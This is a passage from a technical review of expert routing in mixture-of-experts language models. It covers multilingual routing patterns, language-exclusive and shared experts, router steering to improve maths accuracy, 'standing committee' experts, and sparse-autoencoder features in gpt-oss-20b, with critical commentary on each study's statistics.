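In Qwen3-30B-A3B, routing for all 12 languages diverges most from English routing in the first and last layers and least in between, so the curves are U-shaped. The other models mostly follow this pattern, but Phi-3.5-MoE sends every language to the same few experts in its first layer, which Bandarkar and colleagues couldn't explain. In OLMoE, whose training data was almost entirely English, only languages it can partly handle, such as French and Chinese, show a clear U.

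The division in step 3 could exaggerate the early peak, because routing is most even in the early layers and so the divisor is smallest there. But *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* found the same shape in Qwen3-30B-A3B using selections instead of probabilities, without the division. Sampling noise is also an unlikely cause. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) split one language's data in half and measured an overlap of .95 between the experts for the two halves, while the overlap between other languages and English fell almost to zero in the deep layers.

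Differences in subject matter show the opposite pattern to differences in language. Bandarkar and colleagues compared the routing of English maths problems and medical text with that of the English FLORES sentences. The divergence was highest in the middle layers, though the contrast was weaker than between languages.

In the middle layers, the languages that diverge least from English also tend to be those the model understands best, as measured by accuracy on Belebele, a set of reading comprehension questions about FLORES passages. The correlation between divergence and accuracy was between −.80 and −.95 in OLMoE's middle layers, but only between −.40 and −.60 in gpt-oss-20b's. With 12 languages, a correlation weaker than about .58 could easily be chance. Bambara, on which the models do little better than guessing, diverges widely from English at every depth.

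A model would probably perform poorly on a language with little training text and also route it unusually. The correlation between English-like routing and performance therefore doesn't show that such routing makes a model better at a language.

The amount of training text may also explain why other languages use fewer experts than English in the last layers. Bandarkar and colleagues measured how many experts random pairs of tokens from the same sentence shared. In the last layers, the overlap was much higher for other languages than for English. Load balancing keeps English, which makes up most of the training text, from concentrating in a few experts, but it barely constrains a language that makes up little of the text.

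### Picking out individual experts

To find the experts behind these differences, Bandarkar and colleagues went back to selections. For each expert, they calculated:

Δ = fraction of the language's tokens that select the expert − fraction of English tokens that do

Typically, a few experts have a large positive Δ and many have a slightly negative one. In their plot for Swahili, three experts are far above zero and most of the rest are just below it. The negative values occur because both sets of fractions add up to k, so the differences in a layer must add up to zero. If three of a layer's 32 experts have a Δ of .4, the other 29 must average −.04.

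The team then set a threshold, often .3, and called an expert multilingual if its Δ exceeded it for at least one language, so a "multilingual" expert may serve only one. Most of these experts were in the early and late layers. The team used the same method to find maths and medical experts, comparing English text on those subjects with the English FLORES sentences.

In gpt-oss-20b, a threshold of .3 gave 9 maths experts and 63 multilingual experts, with no overlap. Bandarkar and colleagues also found no overlap in the other three models at thresholds of .3 or above. They see this as strong evidence that the models separate language from subject skills.

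The lack of overlap in gpt-oss-20b is weak evidence on its own, because two groups placed at random among the model's 768 experts would have none in common 46% of the time. All 9 maths experts also seem to be in the middle layers, where multilingual experts are rarer, so a chance overlap is even less likely. The lack of overlap in all four models is stronger evidence, but a threshold of .3 leaves out experts with a weaker preference for both.

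### Promoting maths experts in other languages

If a model can solve a problem in English but not in Swahili, the Swahili version may not be reaching the right experts. Bandarkar and colleagues tested this by raising the router's scores for maths experts in the middle layers while the model worked on problems in other languages. The soft version of this intervention added half the standard deviation of the token's router scores to a maths expert's score. The hard version set the maths expert's score to the highest of any expert, which in practice forced the router to select it.

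The maths test was MGSM, which has 250 school problems in each language, and the medicine test was 420 questions per language from Global-MMLU, a multilingual exam. The scores are averages over 10 languages for maths and 14 for medicine, excluding English.

| Model | Layers changed | Maths experts promoted | Maths score | Medical experts promoted | Medicine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8–35 of 48 | 22 | 76.4 → 78.0 | 23 | 68.2 → 69.1 |
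| Phi-3.5-MoE | 8–17 of 32 | 12 | 57.5 → 58.9 | 2 | 57.8 → 58.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4–19 of 24 | 9 | 68.9 → 71.5 | 6 | 63.8 → 64.5 |

All six averages rose, and the team reports that the gains are statistically significant across languages. Results for individual languages varied widely, from a gain of 9.6 points for Swahili maths in gpt-oss-20b to a loss of 4.4 points for Thai maths in Qwen3. English maths scores fell slightly in all three models, which fits the idea that English already uses these experts enough.

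Most other interventions failed:

- Switching experts off never improved the scores, whether they were maths, medical or multilingual experts. The damage was small for multilingual experts in the middle layers and for subject experts in the early and late layers, but large the other way round.
- Promoting maths or medical experts in layers slightly outside the middle range lowered the scores.
- Promoting multilingual experts in the first and last layers as well tended to cancel the gains.

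These failures make it less likely that just any disturbance of the router would have helped. But the team chose the threshold and the strength separately for each model. If they used the test questions to choose, that could inflate gains of one or two points.

The intervention also doesn't make routing in another language match routing in English. In gpt-oss-20b, the hard version could force an expert to run on every token even if it ran on only about 35% of tokens in English maths problems. The gains therefore suggest that maths experts found with English text are useful in other languages, not that matching English routing is best.

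### Exclusive and shared experts

*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* sorts experts by how their use divides among ten languages. At each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers took the 15 experts that each language selected most often. For each of these experts, they calculated:

W = P(expert | language) / Σ P(expert | l), summed over all ten languages l

W is the domain share from the triangle plot, measured on a sample with equal numbers of tokens from each language. An even share would be .1. An expert is exclusive to a language if its W for that language is above .4, and shared if no language reaches that level.

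The word "exclusive" implies more than the rule requires, because an exclusive expert can get up to 60% of its tokens from the other nine languages. An expert that gets 45% of its tokens from Spanish and 45% from French would count as exclusive to both.

The classification also depends on which languages are in the sample. Five of the ten use the Latin alphabet, but only Bengali uses the Bengali script. An expert that handled Latin letters equally in all five languages would have a W of .2 for each and count as shared, while an expert that handled Bengali letters would count as exclusive.

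The exclusive experts are mostly in the early and late layers. They are rare for languages such as German, Spanish and Korean, which have plenty of training data but don't dominate it. In the main text, the two dominant languages, English and Chinese, have the largest number of exclusive experts, but in the appendix the low-resource languages, Swahili and Bengali, have the most.

Related languages tend to use the same experts. In the final layer, Russian is routed like Ukrainian, and Simplified Chinese like Traditional Chinese and Japanese. The researchers attribute these groups to language families and writing systems. Japanese is not in the same family as Chinese but borrows many of its characters, so the writing system must matter in at least that case. Routing similarity also stays steadier across layers for related languages than for unrelated ones, which differ most in the first and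 last layers.

### What happens without the exclusive experts

The same researchers then blocked a language's exclusive experts in five early, five middle or five late layers, and tested the model on MGSM.

Blocking a language's exclusive experts in the early layers made the model misread problems. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 53.6% in Bengali and from 54.8% to 6.8% in Swahili, but by less than 6 percentage points in the other six languages. Blocking them in the late layers mainly changed the language of the answers. The share of French problems answered in French fell from 88.0% to 3.6%, though accuracy in French barely changed. The model still answered English problems in English without the English-exclusive experts.

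Blocking exclusive experts in the middle layers did little harm, which the researchers take as evidence that those layers work independently of language. But the middle layers have the fewest exclusive experts, so fewer were blocked there than at other depths. Blocking the same number at each depth would be a fairer comparison.

Some experts exclusive to one language also affect accuracy in others. Blocking the early experts exclusive to Bengali cut accuracy in Swahili from 54.8% to 34.4%, although the two languages share neither a script nor a family. The model may route a minority of Swahili tokens to those experts, which the .4 threshold allows.

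### Steering towards English or Chinese

The researchers also tried to improve weaker languages by raising the scores of shared experts in layers 10 to 39. For this they used only English and Chinese maths problems, with the 20 most selected experts per language and a threshold of .7. They then chose one of the two languages as the source and changed each shared expert's score h to:

h + λ · W · |h|

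W is now the expert's share for the source language, so experts more closely tied to that language get a larger boost. The constant λ sets the boost's overall strength.

On the easiest problems in PolyMath, a multilingual maths benchmark, average accuracy over six languages rose from 80.8% to 82.7% with English as the source and to 81.5% with Chinese. Steering in early or late layers instead lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The method is sensitive to the value of λ. The gains are for the best value, about 0.022, and performance fell sharply above 0.026.

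The scores are all multiples of 0.8, which implies 125 problems per language. Steering from English therefore gained 14 correct answers out of 750, 9 of them in Swahili, while steering from Chinese gained 5.

The results are too small to support the paper's conclusion that steering works best between related languages. The paper bases this on English helping French, Spanish and Swahili, and Chinese helping Japanese, but Japanese gained only one correct answer. German is more closely related to English than the other five languages are, yet it gained nothing from English and one correct answer from Chinese.

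Both steering methods promoted middle-layer experts chosen partly using English maths problems, and both raised the average score by one to three points when the source was English. The similar results make a real effect more plausible, but they also mean the second method may have worked by promoting maths experts, as the first did, rather than by bringing languages closer together.

### Languages or tokens

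Languages probably give the clearest maps because their tokens differ so much. As in Amazon's testbed, a router that ignored context could separate Thai from English almost completely, and its experts would look like language specialists.

Parallel text doesn't remove this problem. It holds the subject and meaning fixed, and largely the style, so a difference in routing can't come from the Chinese texts covering different subjects. But the translations still differ in script, vocabulary, grammar and how finely the tokeniser splits their words. A sentence might be split mostly into whole words in English and short fragments in Odia. Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, list this among the limitations of their comparison of Hebrew, Japanese and English talks.

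Shared tokens do seem to explain part of the pattern. In *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) continued training OLMoE on seven languages and compared its final-layer routing across 14. Language pairs with more tokens in common had more similar routing, with a rank correlation of −.56 between token overlap and routing divergence. Belonging to the same language family was a much weaker predictor, at .11. Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their tokens and use similar experts. English and Dutch are both Germanic, but they share only about 9% of their tokens and are routed differently.

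In the first layers, the router probably responds to the input token. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) found that repeated tokens went to mostly the same experts in the first layer, with a similarity of .828, but that context mattered more in the middle layers. In the last layers, the token the model is about to produce may matter more, as it did in OLMoE. An expert in those layers that helps produce French words would look like a French specialist, and removing it could make the model answer in another language.

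But languages with different scripts can share experts. Bar Joseph and colleagues compared the Nemotron-3-Nano model before and after further training on a mix of 60% Hebrew and 40% English. The number of experts that favoured one of the two languages fell from 34 of 128 to one.

These counts are hard to interpret because the team averaged each expert number over all the layers, which combines unrelated experts. But a comparison within each layer supports the trend. The average cosine similarity between Hebrew and English routing (1 means identical patterns) rose from .818 to .957. A language's share of the training data can therefore greatly affect its map, even if its script stays the same.

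The best way to separate language from script is to compare one language written in two scripts. Bandarkar and colleagues mention that, in the middle layers, Arabic in Latin letters and Arabic in its usual script are routed much more similarly than two unrelated languages are. The two versions share few tokens, and shared meaning can't explain the extra similarity because parallel text has the same meaning in every language. The similarity therefore probably comes from the Arabic language itself, which would mean that routing depends partly on language even in the middle layers. The same comparison in the first and last layers would show whether the specialists there respond to the Arabic language or to Arabic script.

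## Experts used in every subject

Experts that serve every subject may receive more of the routing weight than the specialists researchers usually draw routing maps to find. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that a few experts in each layer take much of this weight whatever the subject. They call these experts a standing committee, and conclude that specialisation is far less common than people believe.

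The researchers studied OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The first two have only routed experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts and 64 routed experts, and it selects six of the routed experts for each token. The researchers took their texts from MMLU and merged its 57 subjects into nine domains, including maths, physics, humanities, and business and law.

### How CommitteeAudit picks the members

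The team's procedure, CommitteeAudit, handles each layer separately:

1. Record the router's probabilities at the last token of each question, and average them over the questions in each domain.
2. Check that each domain's routing is distinctive. For each question, let a be the average distance between its routing and that of other questions in its domain, and b the average distance to the nearest other domain. The score is (b − a)/max(a, b), and only domains with a high average score go on to the next step.
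3. Rank the experts in each domain by average probability, and keep those that make the top k in more than 80% of the domains (at least eight of nine).
4. Calculate the mean and variance of each remaining expert's rank across domains. An expert joins the committee unless another one is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

Step 2 is somewhat at odds with the conclusion. Wang and colleagues count an expert's coverage out of nine domains, so all nine apparently passed that step. If so, routing differed enough between subjects to form clusters, even though the top experts were mostly the same.

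Step 4 keeps committees small. In OLMoE's first layer, expert 49 ranks first in every domain, so the committee has only that one member, however many other experts are used in every subject.

The overlap between domains is a better measure of sharing. For each pair of domains, Wang and colleagues divide the number of experts in both top-k lists by the number in at least one of them. The average is about .87 for each model. In OLMoE, this means about 7.5 of one domain's top 8 experts are also in another's, compared with one expected by chance. The lowest overlap in any Qwen3 layer was .53, or about 5.5 of 8 experts.

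### The committee's share of the routing weight

Committees had between one and five members. The table groups the layers by committee size and gives the range of the committees' share of the routing weight in each group. The figure in brackets is the share a committee of that size would have if k experts split all the weight equally.

| Members | OLMoE | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
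| 1 | 14.5–21.5% (12.5%) | 14.2–20.6% (12.5%) | 20.4–23.6% (16.7%) |
| 2 | 26.8–34.4% (25%) | 26.7–36.8% (25%) | 31.5–46.3% (33.3%) |
| 3 | 43.9–44.0% (37.5%) | 38.9–50.9% (37.5%) | 44.3–60.7% (50%) |
| 4 | none | 52.6–54.0% (50%) | 65.5–70.5% (66.7%) |
| 5 | none | 67.0% (62.5%) | none |

In Wang and colleagues' figures, the committee takes more than half of the weight in 10 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 26 layers, 5 of Qwen3's 48 and none of OLMoE's 16, although they write that it consistently takes the majority. A layer's share depends mostly on how many members step 4 admits, though they also describe committees growing stronger in the middle layers.

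Most of the shares are only a little above the figures in brackets. If the same eight experts process the last token of every question, any three of them will have about 37.5% of the weight without being favoured over the other five. The same arithmetic explains the large ratios between members and non-members. In layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a committee member has 29.5 times the average weight of the other experts. If six experts shared the weight equally, the ratio for any four of them would be 30, because 58 of the other 60 experts would have no weight.

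It also accounts for the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all experts have equal weight and approaches 1 when one expert has all the weight. The averages were .90 for OLMoE, .92 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and .95 for Qwen3. If k of the N experts shared the weight equally and the rest had none, the coefficient would be 1 − k/N, or .88, .91 and .94. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger pool of experts makes a few of them more dominant, but Qwen3 also selects a smaller fraction of its experts, which is enough to explain the difference.

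Values so close to 1 − k/N suggest that the calculation gave almost no weight to experts outside the top k, although the paper describes averages over all experts. In Qwen3.6, a later model, experts outside the top k received most of the probability on Wikipedia text.

The main finding is therefore that subjects share most of their top k experts, not that two or three experts dominate the rest. This also holds for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has shared experts. Its domains overlap as much as Qwen3's, and every layer has a committee of one to four routed experts. DeepSeek introduced shared experts to handle common computation, but they evidently don't handle all of it. We can't tell whether they reduced the committee's role, because there is no matching model without them to compare.

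### What the members seem to do

To see what the committees handle, Wang and colleagues looked for tokens that repeatedly activated the same committee member in at least three domains. In OLMoE and Qwen3, these included "Which", "What", "Suppose", question marks, and common words such as "the" and "in". Chemical symbols, biomedical identifiers and financial jargon went to many different experts, depending on the context. Wang and colleagues therefore propose that the models have a core of experts for reasoning and syntax, surrounded by experts that supply knowledge of particular subjects.

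It is plausible that these experts handle syntax, since every subject needs articles and question marks. The evidence that they handle reasoning is weaker, because a router that sends "Suppose" to an expert may be responding only to the word. The scattered jargon doesn't show much specialisation outside the committee, unless the experts that receive chemical symbols also receive other chemistry tokens.

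Wang and colleagues also blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. Blocking it in layer 1 cut accuracy on MMLU from 39% to 19%, and blocking it in layer 26 cut accuracy to 3%. The share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to between 33% and 38%. These experts matter, but the team did not block equally busy experts outside the committee for comparison.

The 3% accuracy is too low to be explained by lost knowledge alone. With the committee in layer 26 blocked, the model still answered 62% of the questions, but only about one in twenty of those answers was correct. Random guessing among four options would get one in four right. Blocking the committee must have disrupted how the model selects or writes an answer, which fits the idea that the committee does general work. Blocking any experts that run on nearly every question might have the same effect.

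### Committees on the maps

On a heatmap, a committee member appears as a column that is dark in every row. Expert B's column in the four-expert example was also even, but no darker than chance. A committee member is a generalist like B, but with a heavy load instead of an ordinary one.

A triangle plot puts an expert in the centre if it is used equally in all three subjects, however often it runs. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and top-8 routing, and three of the experts run on every token, taking 3/8 of all selections. If the other 61 each serve one subject, the plot has three dots in the centre and 61 in the corners, and the layer looks almost completely specialised. The plot would show how heavily the three central experts are used only if the dots were sized by token count.

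CommitteeAudit can also include experts that wouldn't be in the centre of the triangle, because step 3 uses ranks within each domain. An expert might receive 90% of maths tokens, 30% of legal tokens and 30% of biology tokens, and rank in the top eight for all three. With equal samples from each domain, its domain shares would be .60 for maths and .20 for each of the others, so its dot would lie well towards the maths corner.

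### One expert or six

Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *MoE Lens*, found concentrated routing in DeepSeekMoE, an earlier model that also selects 6 of 64 routed experts and has two shared ones. They plotted the fraction of tokens from English text, French reading-comprehension passages and school maths problems that went to each expert. In each domain, a few experts received far more than the 9.4% of tokens expected by chance, and most showed little preference for any domain.

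They report that very few experts handle over half of the routing decisions in a domain. It would take at least four experts to exceed half, because no expert can receive more than a sixth of the selections. They treat the busiest experts as specialists, while Wang and colleagues treat theirs as generalists, and a heatmap row with selections concentrated in a few experts is compatible with either label.

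Chaudhari and colleagues then asked how much the top-weighted expert contributes on its own. They used early decoding, which applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to see which next token it would predict. At each layer, they compared two versions of the hidden state:

- the state entering the expert layer, plus the output of the top-weighted expert
- the same state, plus the weighted outputs of all six selected experts

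The two versions predicted nearly the same tokens, and their cosine similarity was as high as .95 in some layers. However, both contain the same incoming state, which could account for much of the similarity. Suppose the incoming state has length 4, and two expert outputs of length 1 are at right angles to it and to each other. The outputs have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding each to the incoming state gives two vectors with a similarity of 16/17, or .94. Comparing the outputs without the incoming state would be a fairer test.

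The perplexity test doesn't have this problem. Using only the top-weighted expert instead of all six raised perplexity by about 5%, so the other five add little to the model's predictions on these texts. This suggests that each token needs few routed experts. It doesn't show that a layer needs few, because the result would be the same whether one expert had the highest weight on every token or 64 specialists each had the highest weight on their own tokens.

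### Whether sharing rules out specialists

Wang and colleagues are right to reject the simple idea that a mixture-of-experts model has one block of experts for maths and another for law. Some sharing of experts between subjects may even be useful. In Amazon's testbed, the best router reserved experts for only about half of the tokens and let the rest go to any expert. Wang and colleagues also suggest that load balancing may hold models back by working against committees, but they trained no models to test this.

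Their maps also come from a narrow sample of tokens. MMLU questions are short English texts with multiple-choice answers, and the team measured the committees at the last token. In the usual format, every question ends with "Answer:", so the last token would be identical. If the team used that format, the comparison is similar to the earlier control on shared tokens. It would show that a question's subject barely affects which experts process that token, but not much about which experts process the subject's own vocabulary.

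The same committees are unlikely to handle all text, given how OLMoE was trained. An expert that ran on every token would carry eight times the load it would have if tokens were spread evenly, and the balancing loss discourages this. Muennighoff and colleagues found that OLMoE spread ordinary web text fairly evenly over its experts. The committee members may therefore specialise in exam questions, or in the words that end those questions. A later section covers how question format affects individual neurons.

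To check whether the committees depend on the multiple-choice format, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on web text in ten languages, sorted into four language groups. DeepSeek-V2-Lite again had committees of one to four experts, which received between 12% and 66% of the weight in the 14 layers they list. They conclude that the committees don't depend on the format.

But the members were mostly different. Only 8 of the 28 committee places in those layers were filled by experts also on the MMLU committee for the same layer, and six layers had no member in common. About one match would be expected by chance, so some experts seem to be used for both kinds of text, while the use of the others appears to depend on the input. The test compared groups of languages, so it doesn't show whether different subjects share experts outside exam questions.

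Membership also depends on the number of experts selected, k. When Wang and colleagues changed k in OLMoE from 8 to 6, only 39% of the original members stayed on the committee, and with k = 12 fewer than 30% did. Changing k alters the hidden states in later layers, and the rule in step 4 can drop an expert after a small change in rank, so the change in membership doesn't necessarily mean the experts' roles changed.

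*DBES* reports a different result for the same family of models, based on counts of the experts used for every token a model generates. Its isolation score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between a domain's routing and that of the other domains, so a score of 1 would mean that the domain shared no experts with the others. Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between .44 and .64 on nine sets of problems in areas such as law, medicine and programming. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower, between .22 and .40.

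These scores can't be compared directly with the overlap of top-k sets. They could also exaggerate the isolation, because the problem sets differ in format as well as subject. Still, they show that Qwen3's routing can differ considerably between domains when the count covers more than the last token of an exam question.

Even at the last token, a subject's top k experts could leave out its specialists. Suppose eight experts run on 80% of questions in every subject, and a ninth runs on 30% of chemistry questions and no other questions. Chemistry's top eight would be the same as every other subject's and would omit the ninth expert, a pure chemistry specialist.

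*What Gets Activated* reports that in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE, general experts account for most activations and a minority of experts favour one of three tasks. In DeepSeek-MoE, reducing the router's scores for the experts that favour sentiment analysis lowered accuracy on that task from 60.8% to 55.6%, while increasing those scores raised accuracy to 62.4%. Experts with little weight on a heatmap can therefore still affect the model's answers.

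Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, claim to find a maths expert in each of ten models, including OLMoE and versions of Qwen3. Their score multiplies how often an expert runs on maths questions by how strongly it favours informative tokens over common ones. This lowers the rank of experts that run often but only on words like "the". Tripling the router's weight for the top-scoring expert improved every model's accuracy on a sample of maths questions.

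But the score doesn't use any text from other subjects. An expert that handles the informative words in every subject would also score highly on maths, so Do and colleagues may have found useful generalists rather than maths specialists. Boosting the same expert on law questions would help to show which it is.

Experts used in every subject may also have narrow jobs, like the expert in an earlier example that only closed brackets. Herbst and colleagues conclude that most experts perform narrow linguistic or semantic tasks, which can arise in any domain. Another explanation, from Lasy and colleagues, is that one expert covers many unrelated narrow topics. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* attributes the use of the same experts across subjects to similar hidden states.

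According to *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, different domains rely on largely different neurons even within the experts they share.

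## gpt-oss-20b: narrow features behind a flat map

In October 2026, Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 24 layers of 32 experts and top-4 routing. Its map was also nearly flat, so they looked for narrower patterns and concluded that each expert specialises in several unrelated topics. Herbst and colleagues had concluded in April 2026 that each expert performs one narrow task. Either account could explain a flat map, but they differ on whether one short description can cover everything an expert does.

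### Repeating the Mixtral test

Lasy and colleagues ran the model on about 10 million tokens from 16 subsets of the Pile, including scientific papers, legal text, code and web pages. In layers 4, 12 and 20, they calculated each expert's routing preference for each subset, where 1 means no preference.

In a plot of preferences for a few randomly selected experts, some spike on GitHub code or arXiv papers. In the distribution over all pairs of an expert and a subset, most preferences are close to 1.

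With 32 experts and 16 subsets, each layer has 512 expert-subset pairs, so a few are likely to have values far from 1 even if the layer has little specialisation. A paper that showed only the experts with the largest spikes would make the layer look highly specialised. Picking a handful of experts at random avoids this bias but still doesn't show how common the spikes are, as the full distribution would.

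The spread of the preferences matters more than their centre, because each expert's preferences must average 1 when weighted by subset size. Suppose the subsets were equally large and the layer were fully divided into eight groups of four experts, with each group serving its own two subsets. Every expert would then have a preference of 8 for its two subsets and 0 for the other 14. Of the 512 pairs of expert and subset, 448 would be at 0, 64 at 8 and none near 1.

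In the real layers, most pairs are at 1 or somewhat below, as a few spikes would produce. For example, if GitHub supplies 10% of the sample and an expert has a preference of 4 for it, GitHub makes up 40% of the expert's tokens. The expert's preferences for the other subsets must then average 0.67.

The plot rules out a layer made up mostly of specialists in these subsets, but not one with a couple of them. If 2 of the 32 experts were specialists and the rest were perfect generalists, 480 of the 512 pairs would still be at exactly 1.

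The Pile's subsets are also divided by source, so they may not match the model's own domains. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that a domain could span parts of several subsets or depend on grammar instead of subject. But for many plausible divisions by subject, they would expect at least some subsets to line up with the domain boundaries. For example, an expert for medicine should favour the biomedical papers even if it also receives medical web pages.

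The map isn't flat for every kind of text, either. The Pile is mostly English, and Bandarkar and colleagues had already found 63 experts in the same model that strongly favour a language other than English.

### Sparse autoencoder features

To look for finer patterns, Lasy and colleagues broke the hidden states down into features. A hidden state in gpt-oss-20b has 2,880 numbers, but the model probably needs to represent far more than 2,880 concepts. According to the theory of superposition, a model does this by giving each concept its own direction (a pattern across many of the numbers) and letting the directions overlap slightly. Each number is then part of the patterns for many unrelated concepts.

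A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions from examples. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder turns the hidden state x into a much longer list of numbers, z, and sets all but the largest few to zero. The decoder then uses the remaining values to produce x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants b and c to minimise the squared difference between x and x̂. Because the decoder gets only a few values for each token, each position in z, called a feature, tends to come to represent a pattern that recurs in the text.

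The team used existing autoencoders for gpt-oss-20b. These have 131,072 features per layer, of which 64 or 128 are active for a typical token. They trained their own autoencoders for OLMoE, with 32,768 features and 32 active at a time.

Researchers find out what a feature stands for by collecting the texts in which it is most active and asking a person or a language model what those texts have in common. Nobody chooses the meaning in advance. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, one feature responds to "bruised" and other words for injuries, and another to "diode", "resistor" and "rectifier".

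Features are well suited to studying a router because the router is linear. An expert's score is wᵢ · x, where wᵢ is its row of the router matrix. Replacing x with the autoencoder's reconstruction gives:

hᵢ ≈ constant + Σ z_f (wᵢ · d_f), summed over the active features f

Here z_f is the feature's activation and d_f is its direction, a column of W_dec. If z_f is 3 and wᵢ · d_f is 0.5, the feature adds 1.5 to the expert's score. This is approximate, partly because the autoencoders take the hidden state from before the layer's attention and the router takes it from after, so the features miss whatever attention adds in that layer.

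### One domain or several unrelated topics

Text contains far more narrow topics, such as injuries or circuit components, than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle many of them. Lasy and colleagues consider two ways in which a model could share them out:

- **Domain specialisation hypothesis:** Similar topics go to the same expert. One expert might handle anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, which together make up medicine.
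- **Superposed specialisation hypothesis:** Each expert handles a collection of topics that have little to do with each other.

The team picked expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b at random, and it fits the superposed hypothesis. Its description covers words for injuries, code and mathematical notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components. Another expert responds to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices. Experts like these would receive some tokens from almost every subset of the Pile, which would make the map look flat.

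To test the hypotheses on all the experts in a layer, Lasy and colleagues measured how varied each expert's features are:

1. Find the 20 features that do most to get the expert selected. The team calculated the gap between the expert's score and the score it has to beat, and estimated how much each feature adds to that gap.
2. Have a language model describe each feature from the texts in which it is most active.
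3. Turn the descriptions into vectors and group them into about 50 clusters of similar meaning.
4. Count how many clusters the expert's 20 features fall into.

An expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues say that an expert with a single domain should score 1. An expert whose 20 features were assigned at random to 50 equal clusters would score 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 16.6, on average. The real experts are about a third of the way from that random score to 1. Lasy and colleagues conclude that experts have some thematic coherence but mostly cover unrelated topics.

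But a score of 1 is too strict a standard for a domain specialist. An expert in gpt-oss-20b runs on about an eighth of all tokens, so even a coherent domain would probably span several of the 50 clusters. Anatomy and diseases could easily be in different clusters, and an expert covering both would then have the same count as one covering anatomy and spices. Measuring the distance between an expert's features would be a better test.

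The random score may also be too high. Clusters are rarely equal in size, and if five of them held half of all the features, the random score would be about 13.4. Shuffling the real features between experts would give a fairer baseline, and might show that the experts are less coherent than they seem.

The method also assigns each feature to at most one expert. If two experts both specialised in medicine, each would lose some medical features to the other and get less typical features in their place, which could make both look more varied than they are. The results come from only the deepest layer tested in each model, so earlier layers may differ.

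### Predicting the router's selections

Lasy and colleagues also trained a simple classifier for each expert to predict, from a token's active features, whether the router would select that expert. They compared its predictions with those based on the token alone, on the token and the one before it, and on the 128 largest values in the hidden state.

The table gives F1 scores for gpt-oss-20b. F1 combines precision, the fraction of predicted selections that are correct, with recall, the fraction of actual selections that the classifier finds. For an expert that received an eighth of the tokens, a classifier that always predicted selection would score about .22.

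| Layer | Single token | Token pair | Largest hidden-state values | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | .47 | .54 | .52 | .57 |
| 8 | .44 | .51 | .64 | .70 |
| 12 | .30 | .36 | .59 | .73 |
| 16 | .34 | .41 | .56 | .44 |
| 20 | .37 | .41 | .63 | .79 |

In layer 12, features predict routing far better than tokens, so the router must depend heavily on context beyond the previous word. In layer 4, token pairs predict routing almost as well as features. Tokens are also more informative in OLMoE, where the scores in layer 11 were .56 for single tokens, .63 for pairs and .74 for features. This fits the strong vocabulary specialisation that Muennighoff and colleagues found in that model.

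Features would also predict when a purely medical expert is selected, so accurate prediction from them doesn't show that an expert's topics are unrelated. Lasy and colleagues therefore also limited how many features the classifier could use per token. In layer 12, F1 was .19 with one feature, .43 with 16 and .73 with all 128. They argue that routing must depend on many distinct concepts, but those concepts could still belong to one domain. For example, features for courts, contracts and clauses could all help predict when a legal expert will run.

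The results also depend on the quality of the autoencoder. In layer 16, the reconstruction misses 19% of the variance in the hidden states, the most of any layer, and features predict routing less well than the largest hidden-state values do. An autoencoder with only 64 active features misses 23% and scores .30. But reconstruction can't be the only factor, because layer 4 has the second-lowest score even though its reconstruction is the best of the five, missing 4%.

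### Why unrelated topics might share an expert

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might group unrelated topics, one of which is interference. If an expert handles two topics that often occur together, such as anatomy and diseases, both will often be active for the same token, and the expert must keep their computations separate. Injuries and circuit components rarely occur together, so an expert can use the same neurons for both with little risk of interference. The router could therefore reduce interference by sending related topics to different experts.

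*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) studied how toy models divide 100 artificial features among 10 experts. Experts that represented more features cleanly generally ran less often on arbitrary inputs, but much more often when their own features were present. This supports the idea that an expert can specialise in a set of features, but not specifically the idea that those features should be unrelated to each other.

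The trade-off also involves more than interference, because related topics may need similar processing, and putting them in one expert would let it learn that processing once. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by meaning or by the processing they need.

The other argument is that a narrow load-balancing scope spreads each domain's tokens over all the experts, so every expert ends up with a small part of each domain, such as medicine or law.

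This depends on the balancing scope, the set of tokens over which training balances the load, rather than on the size of the training batch. OLMoE's batches held 4 million tokens, enough to cover many domains, so the argument applies to OLMoE only if training balanced the load over a smaller set. OpenAI hasn't published the batch size for gpt-oss-20b. Training otherwise identical models with narrow and wide scopes, then repeating the cluster test, would show whether balancing makes experts' topics more varied.

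Specialisation may also change direction during training. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* measures it with an index based on autoencoder features and reports that it doesn't rise steadily as the model improves.

### Experts that perform one narrow task

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts are fine-grained task experts rather than domain specialists or simple sorters of words. Their main example is expert 17 in the last layer of OLMoE, which closes brackets in LaTeX.

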